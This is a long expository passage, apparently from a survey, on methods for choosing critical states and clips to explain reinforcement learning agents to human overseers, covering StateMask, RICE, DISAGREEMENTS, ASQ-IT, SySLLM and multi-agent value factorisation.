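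None of these tests measures what people learn from the chosen steps. In the EDGE paper's user study, 11 of 15 people who saw the critical steps EDGE chose identified the better-trained of two agents, compared with 10 of 15 who saw saliency maps. When all 30 participants saw both kinds of explanation, 21 found EDGE's more helpful for understanding why an agent won or lost.

Cheng and colleagues asked 41 people which method's critical steps best matched their intuition. Of these, 71% chose StateMask for a nearly optimal agent and 59% chose it for a weaker one, though such preferences don't measure understanding.

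### Practising from critical states

If a step decides the result, an agent might improve by practising from there. RICE uses the mask network in this way:

1. With a set probability, it runs the current agent, finds the most critical state in that run and returns the simulator to it. Otherwise, it starts a run in the usual place.
2. The agent continues training from that state. It earns its normal reward plus a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.
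3. To measure unfamiliarity, RICE trains one network to predict the output of another, fixed network. The prediction error is large for states that the agent has seldom visited, and it shrinks as they become familiar.

Cheng and colleagues compared this procedure with ordinary further training and with a version of it that started from randomly chosen states. The table gives the average final reward in six tasks, the first four of which involve simulated robots. Higher numbers are better in every task.

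| Task | Before | Ordinary further training | Random states | StateMask's critical states | RICE's critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,649 | 3,662 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,970 | 3,983 | 3,983 |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.11 | −2.69 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,132 | 2,136 | 2,139 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −25.94 | −20.07 | −20.02 |
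| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 11.72 | 16.28 | 17.03 |

In the four robot tasks, random states produced 86% to 94% of the gain that RICE's critical states did, so using the critical states added little. The choice mattered much more in driving, where random states produced about a fifth of the gain, and in network defence, where they made the agent worse. RICE's mask network and the original StateMask led to almost the same results.

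In one driving example, the agent's car changed lanes into the path of another car and later collided with it. The mask network marked the lane change as the critical step, rather than the collision. After retraining, the agent took a different route and avoided the crash.

Retraining an agent only from critical states can make it worse. In driving, the StateMask paper's retraining method, which does this without an exploration bonus, reduced the reward from 10.30 to 7.62. Performance can drop because the agent learns to succeed from the critical states but not as well from the normal start. In a software security task, an agent retrained this way succeeded 50.8% of the time from critical states but only 36.2% of the time from the normal start. Mixing the two kinds of start during retraining raised success from the normal start to 58.4%, and adding the exploration bonus raised it to 68.2%.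 Across the tasks, starting a quarter or half of the runs from critical states generally worked best.

The importance scores also exposed a flaw in the security task. The agent sometimes repeated an action several times and received a similar reward each time, but the mask network rated only the first action as important. Cheng and colleagues found that the task calculated each reward by comparing the current state with the initial state instead of the previous one. In a separate experiment, they corrected this, rescaled the rewards and trained a new agent, which succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 42% before.

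RICE can't help an agent that has hardly explored. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the original agent stayed near the start. None of the states it had visited were useful places to practise, so RICE helped no more than its exploration bonus alone would have.

Cheng and colleagues point out that a critical state is also a poor place to practise if the agent already takes the best action there. Some later work on training therefore looks for states where the agent could improve. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) defines critical states as those where changing the policy brings larger gains. By this definition, a robot that already acts perfectly has no critical states, although a random turn at the junction would still be disastrous.

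*CARL* (2025) trains agents only on actions from highly critical states and finds that these states have higher action entropy than others. Huang and colleagues instead look for states with low action entropy. This suits explanation better than training because it can reveal important choices the agent has already learned.

For agents that use websites, *RMSWeb* (2026) compares successful and failed runs of the same task. It searches backwards for the last point where the agent was in a similar state in both runs but took different actions, and the difference fits a known type of failure. The failed run provides a realistic mistake, so the method doesn't need a random action. But the runs may differ in other ways that also affected the result.

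*Critical-State RL* (2026), which deals with agents that use software tools over several turns, uses "critical state" to mean a class of similar situations instead of a single state. It defines critical states relative to a particular policy and a reference policy, and requires a way to judge success within a few turns. A list of critical states made for training may therefore go out of date as the agent improves, and may leave out the skills a manager wants to see.

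### What does a random action stand for?

A random action is a crude model of a mistake. A robot with a worn wheel drifts slightly to one side rather than suddenly reversing. Random actions can also take an agent into situations it never met in training. The loss then depends partly on how well the agent copes with unfamiliar states, not just on how important the original choice was.

Random actions also share a weakness with the average Q-value. If only a few of many steering angles lead over the edge of the staircase, a random angle will usually avoid it, so a mask network may randomize the step.

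*Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) uses small, harmful disturbances instead. Its method, SCRIM, is for agents that learn by imitating demonstrations. It trains an adversary that can change each part of the agent's action by only a limited amount, and a second network that estimates the effect on future reward. It then uses both to score every state in the demonstrations. Beside the stairs, the adversary would learn to steer slightly towards the edge, so the state should score highly even if most steering errors there are harmless.

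This simulates a worn wheel better than a random turn does, but it may overstate the danger, because real faults don't always push in the worst direction. The right kind of disturbance depends on what the manager is worried about. Random actions show where the robot's skill matters at all, and small disturbances show where it needs precision.

### Steps that back each other up

Suppose the robot has to scan a parcel's label and gets two chances, at steps 50 and 60. It normally scans both times, but one scan is enough, and it loses 100 points only if it misses both. If we randomize one step at a time, the robot still makes the other scan and loses nothing, so neither step seems to matter.

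A mask network can randomize both steps in the same run, so it can discover that at least one scan is necessary. With a bonus of 0.3, and assuming that a random action always misses the scan, the possible results are:

| Steps randomized | Bonus | Loss | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 50 only | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Step 60 only | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.6 | 100 | −99.4 |

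The network should keep one scan and randomize the other, but either choice works equally well, so two equally good networks could give opposite explanations of the same robot. A viewer who saw only the scan at step 60 might also conclude that the robot leaves scanning until the last moment. Training several mask networks and comparing which scans they keep could reveal the problem.

Effects can also cancel out. Suppose randomizing a good decision lowers the total reward by 20 points and randomizing a bad one raises it by 20. Randomizing both leaves the total unchanged, so StateMask could label both as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this for steps in the same run. Because the objective compares average rewards, a gain in one run could also offset a loss in another.

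StateMask explains each agent separately, while Maliha and Hougen (2025), in *MAGIC-MASK*, extend masking to several agents.

### From single runs to the whole policy

As a global explanation, a mask network has an advantage over EDGE's fixed weights because it scores states, so it can identify the junction whether the robot gets there at step 100 or step 280. The scores can also make strategic sense in a long game. In StateMask's StarCraft II example, the early steps, when the agent gathered resources and built its army, were critical, but the final attack was not. By then the enemy army was gone, and the agent's units would destroy the remaining buildings without further orders.

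But a score for every state doesn't explain the agent's strategy. The scores don't show that the early building made the later attack possible, or whether the agent would attack the same way against a stronger opponent. Cheng and colleagues leave it to future work to turn critical states into strategies that people can understand.

Ranking steps within each run also marks steps in runs where nothing important happened. A method that marks the top 10% of every 300-step trip always picks 30 steps. Forty trips a day would produce 1,200 marked steps, many of them at the same junction. Comparing the mask network's probabilities across trips would remove the false alarms from uneventful trips, but someone would still have to choose a few clips from the remaining steps.

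## How can the selection fit what a viewer knows and wants to find out?

A selection method could predict what a manager will infer from a set of clips, then choose clips that lead to the right conclusion. It could also base the selection on what the manager wants to know, since someone choosing between two robots needs different clips from someone investigating a near miss.

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, treat the first idea as an optimization problem:

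maximize ρ(π̂(T, M), π*) over all sets T of k examples.

Each example is a state and the action the agent took there. M is a computer model of the viewer, π̂(T, M) is the policy that M reconstructs from the examples in T, π* is the agent's real policy, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are.

They compared two versions of M. One uses inverse reinforcement learning, for viewers who infer the agent's goal. The other uses imitation learning, for viewers who expect the agent to act as it did in similar states.

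### Trade-offs for viewers who infer goals

A viewer who infers goals learns most from clips in which the agent gives up one thing for another. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) gives the example of a delivery robot that loses 3 points for crossing a patch of mud and 1 point for every step. The viewer knows the map and the possible actions, but not these penalties.

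In the first clip, the robot takes two extra steps to avoid the mud, so the penalty for mud must be at least as large as the penalty for two steps. In the second, a detour would take four extra steps and the robot drives through the mud, so the penalty for mud is no larger than the penalty for four steps.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, every clip gives a condition of this kind:

w · (μ_shown − μ_other) ≥ 0,

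where w lists the weights, and the two μ's list the expected total of each feature on the route shown and on an alternative route. In the first clip, the robot's route has no mud and two extra steps, while the alternative has one patch of mud and no extra steps. With a weight of −1 per step, the condition becomes −w_mud − 2 ≥ 0, so w_mud is −2 or lower. The second clip gives w_mud + 4 ≥ 0, so w_mud is −4 or higher.

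Lage and colleagues start from all the conditions that the agent's full policy implies. Their procedure repeatedly adds the sequence that covers the most conditions not yet covered until it reaches the budget, and fills any spare places at random. A second clip of the same detour would cover no new conditions, so the procedure needs no separate rule against repetition.

HIGHLIGHTS would probably leave out both mud clips, since the two routes differ by only one point in each. But a detour on a grid always adds an even number of steps, so a viewer can predict from these two clips almost every choice the agent makes between crossing a single patch of mud and taking a detour.

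This reasoning assumes that the agent is good at pursuing its goal. If a badly trained robot drives through mud by mistake, the viewer will conclude that it doesn't mind mud.

### Typical cases for viewers who copy

For the imitation model, Lage and colleagues link states by similarity and spread each known action to similar states. At each step, their procedure tries every possible example, predicts the agent's actions in all states not yet shown, and keeps the example that leads to the fewest wrong predictions.

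Suppose the warehouse has 90 similar aisle positions where the robot goes forward and 10 similar junction positions where it turns left. One aisle example could help the viewer predict the robot's action at all 90 aisle positions, so it would come before a junction example. The staircase doesn't affect this choice, because a wrong prediction there counts the same as one in an aisle.

### When the viewer reasons differently

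Lage and colleagues tested both procedures in simulations of a grid of coloured tiles, a small Pac-Man board and HIV treatment. Reconstructions were usually best when the same model selected the examples and rebuilt the policy. In Pac-Man, however, the goal-inferring model rebuilt the policy about as well from examples chosen for imitation as from its own.

They then recruited 147 people online for the grid and the HIV task. In the grid, the agent moved between tiles of five colours, each with its own reward. In the HIV task, it chose which of two drugs to give, based on six measurements of the patient. Each person saw one summary and predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The table compares the participants' accuracy with that of the two computer models in the same states.

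| Task | Examples chosen for | Imitation model | Goal-inferring model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment (guessing: 25%) | imitation | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV treatment | inferring goals | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Coloured grid (guessing: 20%) | imitation | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Coloured grid | inferring goals | 11% | 100% | 37% |

The penalty for a mismatch looks especially clear for the computer models because the researchers picked summaries and test states to show it. People were less sensitive to a mismatch. In the HIV task, those who saw examples chosen for imitation did significantly better. This fits how they described their reasoning, since 78% said they had looked for similar cases and only one person described inferring a goal.

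In the grid, the choice of examples made no difference. The 20 people who described inferring a goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for the 11 who described copying. Within the first group, neither kind of summary helped more than the other. Most descriptions were too vague to classify, and the two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how hard they tried.

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, also found that people whose reasoning resembled inverse reinforcement learning were best at predicting a robot's actions. A method could therefore encourage this kind of reasoning instead of adapting to however the viewer reasons. Narayan had participants correct wrong demonstrations and explain their predictions, and the results suggest that this helped them remember the policy for longer.

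Viewers may also focus on the wrong features. Some people in the grid study thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to colour. Neither model would predict this mistake.

### Starting from what the viewer already believes

A manager who already knows that the robot avoids mud needs a different next clip from one who thinks mud makes no difference to it. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) chose demonstrations based on what a viewer would probably expect the robot to do instead. Lee and colleagues later reported that people did better on tests of ideas taught late in the lesson but worse on those taught early. They suspect that the lesson moved on too quickly.

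Their 2024 method therefore tests the viewer along the way. It keeps many guesses about what the viewer might believe the rewards are, and each demonstration or test answer makes some of these guesses more likely and others less likely. After a wrong answer, the viewer sees the correct route, another demonstration aimed at the misunderstanding, and another test. Compared with a baseline, this reduced the regret in people's test answers by 43%. Regret here means how much worse their predicted routes were than the best ones.

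Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein take a fully Bayesian approach in a paper for the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). They represent the viewer's belief as a probability distribution over possible reward functions and update it after each demonstration. Some earlier Bayesian methods worked only if the true reward function was on a fixed list of candidates, but this one allows a continuous range of reward functions.

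The method gives each possible demonstration step the score

P(a | s, R*) / average of P(a | s, R̃),

where R* is the agent's true reward function and the average covers reward functions R̃ drawn from the viewer's current belief. The probabilities come from a model in which the agent usually, but not always, takes the best action. If the robot goes around the mud with probability 0.9 and the viewer expects this with probability 0.3, the step scores 3. A turn that the viewer already expects with probability 0.9 scores only 1. The method then plans a whole sequence of steps with the highest total score.

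A ratio could also wrongly favour unusual behaviour over the robot's normal choice. Something the robot does 5% of the time would score 10 if the viewer expected it 0.5% of the time.

Choudhury and colleagues report that their method improved a simulated viewer's estimates in a small grid with three goals. They give no figures for the improvement and leave tests with people to future work.

### Comparing two agents

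Two well-trained robots will probably both treat the staircase as their most important junction and turn left there. A manager who watches a HIGHLIGHTS summary of each could see nearly the same clips twice and learn nothing about how the robots differ.

*I Don't Think So* introduces DISAGREEMENTS, an algorithm that looks for states in which two agents would act differently. It works as follows:

1. One agent, the leader, acts in a simulator. In every state, the algorithm also checks what the other agent, the disagreer, would do.
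2. If their actions differ, the disagreer continues from that state on its own for a few steps: 5 in Frogger and 10 in a highway driving task.
3. The algorithm records where the disagreer went, returns it to the point of disagreement and lets the leader carry on.
4. After ten runs, the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.
5. The algorithm ranks the disagreements and picks five for each choice of leader, leaving out clips that overlap too much. The viewer sees both agents on the same screen.

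To rank a disagreement, the algorithm compares the states that the two agents reach at the end of the clip. It rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, adds together both agents' values for each final state, and takes the difference between the two sums. Judging by the outcome filters out trivial disagreements, such as whether to pass a car on the left or the right. These made-up values for two warehouse robots show how it works:

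| Disagreement | Robot A's final state, valued by A and B | Robot B's final state, valued by A and B | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a trolley on the left or right | 0.80 + 0.80 | 0.80 + 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Catch or miss the one-way door | 0.90 + 0.80 | 0.50 + 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Go fast past people or take a slow detour | 0.90 + 0.40 | 0.40 + 0.90 | 0 |

The score is high when both agents rate the same outcome as better. In the last row, each robot rates its own result higher, so the ratings cancel out and the disagreement scores zero. But a manager choosing between a fast robot and a careful one would need to see this clip. The score is better suited to finding differences in skill than in priorities.

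The two user studies fit this pattern. In the first, 74 people compared three Frogger agents with average scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. One group watched DISAGREEMENTS summaries and the other watched a separate HIGHLIGHTS video of each agent. The DISAGREEMENTS group was significantly better at picking the stronger agent in all three pairs. Many HIGHLIGHTS viewers thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because of a single clip of it jumping back and forth between logs.

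In this study, only the DISAGREEMENTS group saw both agents respond to the same situation, so the improvement could come from the side-by-side view rather than from the choice of states. Showing both agents side by side in states chosen for their high stakes would separate the two explanations.

In the second study, 45 people judged which of two highway drivers gave more weight to things like speed or keeping its distance. DISAGREEMENTS was significantly better in only one of the two comparisons, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one driver happened to show it only in the bottom lane. In the other comparison, the DISAGREEMENTS clips were misleading on one question. The road ahead of one driver was empty in these clips, so it drove faster and seemed to give distance less weight than it did. Most people found the two methods equally helpful.

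### Searching for a suspected fault

A manager who has heard that the robot sometimes backs towards the stairs wants to ask for a clip of that instead of waiting for one to turn up. Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Qian and Unhelkar in which people could request particular demonstrations. Results were best when people chose some of the demonstrations and the system chose others.

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a tool that lets users search an agent's runs for clips of the behavior they want to see. It treats the agent as a black box, so it needs recorded runs but no Q-values. An expert first defines simple true-or-false descriptions of a state, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car". The user picks from menus to describe how a clip should start, what should happen in the middle and how it should end. The highway version allows 30,000 queries.

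The tool turns each query into a formula of temporal logic, a language for describing the order of events. For example, a user might want clips that start in lane 1 behind another car, end in lane 4, and include a moment when no car is ahead. The formula is

(lane1 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane4,

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", F means "at some point" and G means "from then on".

The search program reads a recording forwards until it finds the end of a match, then reads backwards to find the start. It never reads a recording more than twice, so it can search a large library quickly. In tests on ten queries, the search took about 0.2 seconds on average, less time than producing the videos took.

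This helps with rare behaviour, such as the robot backing towards the stairs. A suitable query would find every recorded example, even if the robot's Q-values did not indicate danger. But this works only if the expert included "beside the stairs" and "backing up" among the descriptions.

A query can also exclude failures. If the manager asks for clips that start at the junction and end at the bench, every result will show a successful delivery. One participant in the user study made this kind of mistake by adding a destination to see whether the car would fail to reach it. Leaving the end of the clip unspecified avoids the problem.

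In a usability study, 40 people recruited online matched queries to videos and written descriptions after about ten minutes of training. They got about 90% right on four of the six questions and beat random guessing on all six. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

### Finding what makes a car misbehave

Amitai and colleagues then tested whether the tool helps people diagnose a fault. They built a simulated car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. From then on, a second policy controlled the car and tried to hit other cars.

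Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning tried to find the trigger. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five could browse 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips sorted by importance. After a practice task with a different fault, they watched two videos of the crashing car, suggested possible triggers, and then used their tool to check them. An answer scored 3 for the exact trigger, 2 for several suggestions that included it, 1 if partly right, and 0 otherwise. The final answer had to be a single trigger, so it couldn't score 2.

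| Measure | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before using the tool | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| People who named the exact trigger at the end | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

Before checking anything, four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users had suggested the right trigger, compared with two of the eight ASQ-IT users. Three of those four then replaced it with a vaguer answer. They couldn't look for counterexamples, and one remarked that even 100 more clips of the same behaviour wouldn't help to rule anything out. Some HIGHLIGHTS users also complained that clips showed the moments just before a crash but not what had led up to them.

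The final result is encouraging but weak. If the tools were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to ASQ-IT about 32% of the time. The first author also sat with every participant during the task.

The choice of fault also favoured ASQ-IT, because users could describe the trigger exactly by choosing "lane 2" and "above" from the menus. A real fault might depend on something the menus leave out, such as the speed of the car ahead. A user could then find only a rough pattern, however many queries they ran. In the usability study, speed and distance were the features people most often wanted to add.

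### Reading instead of watching

With DISAGREEMENTS and ASQ-IT, viewers have to work out the general pattern from clips. Admoni and colleagues used a language model to find the pattern instead. Their method, SySLLM, uses fixed rules to turn what an agent sees and does at each step into sentences. It records 50 runs in this form and sends them to GPT-4 Turbo, with a description of the task and instructions to look for patterns, unusual behaviour and measures of efficiency.

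The model writes ten summaries. SySLLM converts each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averages the lists, and picks the summary whose list is fifth closest to the average. The closest summaries tend to be too general, while the most distant ones focus on details of particular runs.

One agent could see only the squares around it. SySLLM's summary described this agent as moving forward until it met an obstacle and tending to follow the right-hand wall. A viewer might need to watch many clips to notice this habit. For an agent that acted at random, the summary described repeated, unnecessary actions, such as picking up a key and dropping it again.

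Language models can also invent patterns. To check for this, the researchers asked six graduate students in reinforcement learning to watch about two minutes of video and write their own summaries. The experts then judged the points in SySLLM's summaries that their own had left out. A match counted as 1 and a partial match as 0.5. On average, SySLLM covered 81% of the experts' points, and the experts confirmed 82% of SySLLM's points. All three experts who judged one agent rejected SySLLM's claim that the agent frequently checked for walls.

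This check could miss errors, because the experts watched only a short video while the language model had read about 50 runs. The experts might reject a true statement about something rare or accept a false one that sounded reasonable.

The paper's sample summary, for an agent that unlocks doors, contains at least two apparent mistakes. It gives the number of runs as 70 instead of 50, perhaps because the instructions included 70 as the maximum number of steps. It also implies that the agent had to move closer to distant objects to detect them, although the agent could see every square in front of it. Experts confirmed 86% of the points for this agent, the highest figure among the six agents they assessed. Newer language models may make fewer such errors, but a reader still couldn't recognize any that remained from the text alone.

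### Do written summaries help people recognize an agent?

The user study compared SySLLM's written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos of the door-unlocking agents and kept the answers of 192 people. Participants watched two minutes of complete runs, then rated both kinds of summary. The written summaries received higher ratings on every question, and 75.5% of participants found them better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

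In a second task, each person saw only one kind of summary and had to match it to one of three short videos of different agents. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of summary for any of the three agents, though people who read the text were significantly more confident in their answers for the short-sighted agent.

Participants' comments suggest a reason for this confidence. One participant called the text objective and their own reading of the video subjective. Others liked that the text explained why the agent acted as it did. But the language model had no access to the agent's network or Q-values, so it could only guess the agent's reasons from its behaviour, as a viewer would.

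The matching task was also fairly easy to pass without much understanding, because one of the three agents acted at random. It didn't test whether readers could predict what an agent would do in a new situation.

### What the viewer needs to bring

These methods reduce the number of clips a manager has to watch, but each relies on the manager or an expert in a different way.

| Approach | What it offers | What the viewer needs | What it can miss |
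|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling the viewer | Examples that help predict unseen actions | To reason roughly as the model assumes | Mistakes that no sensible goal explains |
| DISAGREEMENTS | A direct comparison of two agents | A second agent worth comparing | Faults that both agents share, and differences in priorities |
| ASQ-IT | Examples of a suspected behaviour | A suspicion, and menu options that can express it | Problems that nobody thinks to ask about |
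| SySLLM | Patterns across many runs, in plain language | Enough knowledge or evidence to doubt a false claim | Anything that the written descriptions leave out |

Someone new to the robot may not have any suspicions yet. Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS for a general impression and then using queries to explore particular behaviour. Admoni and colleagues propose adding clips to each pattern in a written summary, so readers can check the pattern against what the agent did.

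Clips chosen to illustrate a claim tend to support it, so searching for counterexamples would be a stricter check. If the manager read in a written summary that the robot always slows down near the stairs, they could search for clips in which it doesn't. One such clip would disprove the claim, but finding none would support it only for the situations in the recordings.

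## Why are key events harder to locate when there are many agents?

Suppose the warehouse now has eight robots. At step 60, one presses a switch that unlocks a fire door at the far end of the building. At step 700, another robot takes a shortcut through that door and delivers its parcel on time. Neither moment looks remarkable on its own, and a 40-step clip can't contain both.

Events like these are dispersed across times, places and agents, so no single clip or viewpoint contains them all. Reviewing earlier work in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) say that this dispersion causes difficulties for methods based on key events in multi-agent settings, but they don't test the claim. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) similarly argue in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*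 that observing agents' policies becomes harder as the number of agents grows, but they don't measure the effect. Calculations with the eight robots show how the difficulty arises, and experiments have measured parts of it.

### What five clips can cover

Five 40-step clips show 200 steps, or 20% of one robot's 1,000-step run. Eight robots acting for 1,000 steps take 8,000 steps in total between them. If each clip follows one robot, the same five clips cover 2.5% of that total, and at least three robots have no clip of their own.

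*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a set of simulated StarCraft II battles with larger teams of up to 27 learning agents. Five clips would cover 0.7% of a 1,000-step run with 27 agents.

Giving every robot its own five clips would restore the 20%, but the manager would have 40 clips to watch, which would take 26 minutes and 40 seconds at one step per second. Five clips showing the whole warehouse from overhead would also restore it, provided the manager can follow eight robots at once.

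Treating the team as a single agent can also make HIGHLIGHTS miss events, because its 50-step wait after each chosen state applies to all eight robots. If it chooses the moment when one robot passes the staircase at step 280, it will skip a near miss between two other robots at step 300, even though they are on the other side of the building.

### A cause and an effect 640 steps apart

The switch and the fire door are hard to score as well as hard to show. Suppose the delivery is worth 100 points and the discount factor is 0.99. When the first robot presses the switch, a delivery 640 steps later adds only

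100 × 0.99⁶⁴⁰ ≈ 0.16

points to the Q-value of pressing it. The press then scores about the same as a step along an empty aisle.

Without discounting, the switch press could score highly, but its clip would show a robot touching a switch and driving away. The second robot's clip would show it rolling through an open door. A viewer who saw both clips would still have to guess that the two events were connected.

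Long delays are also a problem with a single robot, but that robot at least benefits from its own work. If each of the eight robots earns its own rewards, the first robot's Q-values reflect the time it lost getting to the switch but not the benefit to the others of pressing it.

### Scoring 65,536 joint actions

A joint action is the combination of actions that all the robots take at one time step. With four actions each, eight robots have 4⁸ = 65,536 joint actions in every state. The range that HIGHLIGHTS uses is then the difference between the best and worst of these.

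The team would have to return to exactly the same state 65,536 times to try each joint action once. Most of the estimates are therefore guesses, and even with only one robot, one bad guess was enough to give an empty aisle a higher score than the staircase.

The range would be hard to interpret even if every estimate were correct. Suppose the robots don't affect one another, so the team's Q-value is the sum of their individual Q-values. The joint range is then the sum of the eight individual ranges, and the gap between the best and average joint actions is the sum of the eight corresponding individual gaps. But the gap between the best and second-best joint actions is only the smallest of the eight individual gaps, because the second-best joint action changes just one robot's action, the one whose change lowers the Q-value least. The table uses the earlier values for the aisle (10, 9.9, 9.9,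 9.8), the one-way door (10, 2, 2, 2) and the staircase (10, 9, 9, −10).

| Where the eight robots are | Range | Best minus second best | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in aisles | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| One beside the staircase, seven in aisles | 21.4 | 0.1 | 6.2 |
| Three at one-way doors, five in aisles | 25 | 0.1 | 18.5 |

The gap to second best is now useless because one robot in an aisle keeps it at 0.1 whatever the others are doing. The range is larger when three robots face moderately important choices than when one robot could fall down the stairs, and it doesn't show which robot made it high. The range is also high much more often. If each of the eight robots independently spends 2% of its time beside the staircase, at least one is there 15% of the time.

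Trained teams may visit only a small part of this space. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) describes three search-and-rescue robots with six yes-or-no features per robot, such as whether it has detected a victim. These features allow 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations, but the trained robots reached only 63, with 577 transitions between them. Boggess and colleagues argue that even a description of this size is too complex for people to understand.

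### When either robot can hold the door

Scoring one robot at a time avoids most of the joint actions. Each of the eight robots has three alternatives to the action it took, so there are only 24 changes to check. This works if the robots don't depend on one another, but it can miss an event that they produce together.

Suppose two robots can each hold open a heavy door for a third. The team earns 10 points if at least one of them holds it, and nothing otherwise.

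| Robot A | Robot B | Reward | Loss if only A changes | Loss if only B changes | Loss if both change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| holds | leaves | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| leaves | leaves | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

When both robots hold the door, each scores zero because the other is a backup. A method that scores agents one at a time therefore misses the event, even though the 10 points depend on what the two robots do together. The same problem arose for the robot with two chances to scan a label, except that its backup was a scan at a different step rather than another robot.

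Changing the actions of two robots at a time would reveal the event. Eight robots form 28 pairs, and each pair has nine ways to change both actions, which makes 252 more checks. But groups of three or four robots could also back one another up. Covering every possible group means checking all 65,535 alternatives to the team's joint action. Methods that attribute a result to particular agents have to find a way to do so with fewer checks.

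Scoring agents one at a time can also overstate their combined effect. If it took both robots to hold the door, either one leaving would lose the full 10 points, so their scores would add up to 20.

### Utilities that look like Q-values

Many teams of agents are trained on a single shared reward, while each agent acts on its own observations. A common training method, value factorization, learns a number for each action of each agent and combines these numbers into an estimate of the team's Q-value. The individual numbers look like ordinary Q-values, so people may want to use them in HIGHLIGHTS.

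Rashid and colleagues point out that the agents' individual value functions are, strictly speaking, utilities, because none of them estimates an expected reward on its own. Each only has to rank its agent's actions so that when every agent picks its highest-utility action, the team gets the joint action with the highest estimated Q-value.

The simplest method, value decomposition networks (VDN), adds the utilities together. No sum can match the rewards for the door. If training samples the four combinations equally often, the closest fit gives each robot a utility of 6.25 for holding the door and 1.25 for leaving. The team's estimated reward is then 12.5 when both hold it, 7.5 when one does and 2.5 when neither does. These utilities imply that when both robots hold the door, the team would lose 5 points if one of them left, when it would actually lose nothing.

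Rashid and colleagues developed QMIX, which replaces the sum with a mixing network. The network can combine the utilities in complicated ways, but raising one agent's utility must never lower the team's estimate:

∂Q_team / ∂uᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i,

where uᵢ is agent i's utility.

A function that obeys this rule can match the door exactly. For example, each robot's utility could be 1 for holding and 0 for leaving, with the team's value equal to 10 times the larger utility. Utilities of 100 and 0 would be just as correct if the team's value were a tenth of the larger one. A robot's gap is 1 in the first case and 100 in the second, so the size of the gap alone doesn't show how much the robot's choice matters to the team. QMIX also changes the mixing weights from state to state, so the same gap can be important at the door and trivial in an aisle.

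The gap becomes meaningful only after mixing. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the difference between a joint action and the best one as

f(q₁, …, q_N) − f(v₁, …, v_N),

where f is the mixing function, qᵢ is the utility of the action that agent i takes and vᵢ is its highest utility. At the door, this gives 0 if one robot leaves and −10 if both do, as it should. But the calculation requires the mixing network and the full state of the environment. Rashid and colleagues note that developers may discard the mixing network after training, because the agents don't need it to act. A company that buys the robots might therefore receive only the utilities.

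Even the mixed values can be wrong. Rashid and colleagues measured this in a small two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe option that always gives a reward of 7 and a risky one that gives 8 if both agents then pick action B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. VDN valued the safe option at 6.94 and the risky one at about 6.35, so the agents took the safe option and received 7. QMIX valued them at 6.93 and 7.92, which is correct after discounting, and the agents received 8. A summary based on VDN's estimates would present the first agent's mistake as the right choice.

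QMIX can't exactly represent the value of an agent's actions when the best one depends on what another agent does at the same moment. For example, two robots that meet head-on in a narrow aisle can pass if both keep left or both keep right, so the best side for each depends on the other's choice. Because these moments involve close coordination, QMIX's estimates may be least reliable where a viewer most wants to see how the team works together. Rashid and colleagues prove the limitation for simple games, but its effect on summaries is an inference.

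### No shared view and no fixed order

Each agent in the StarCraft battles sees only what is within a fixed distance of it, and can't tell whether a teammate outside that range is alive or dead. A warehouse robot with similar limits might park in a corridor that a robot it can't see is about to need. The parked robot's own estimates wouldn't show that the choice mattered, so someone would have to combine the two robots' recordings to see the problem.

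Combining the recordings of several robots into one sequence of events can be difficult if the robots act independently. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, consider agents that have their own policies and local observations but no common clock. They argue that the overall order of tasks is hard to infer from the raw recordings. If each of two robots completes three tasks in a fixed order, there are 20 ways to interleave the six tasks. For eight such robots, there are about 4 × 10¹⁷.

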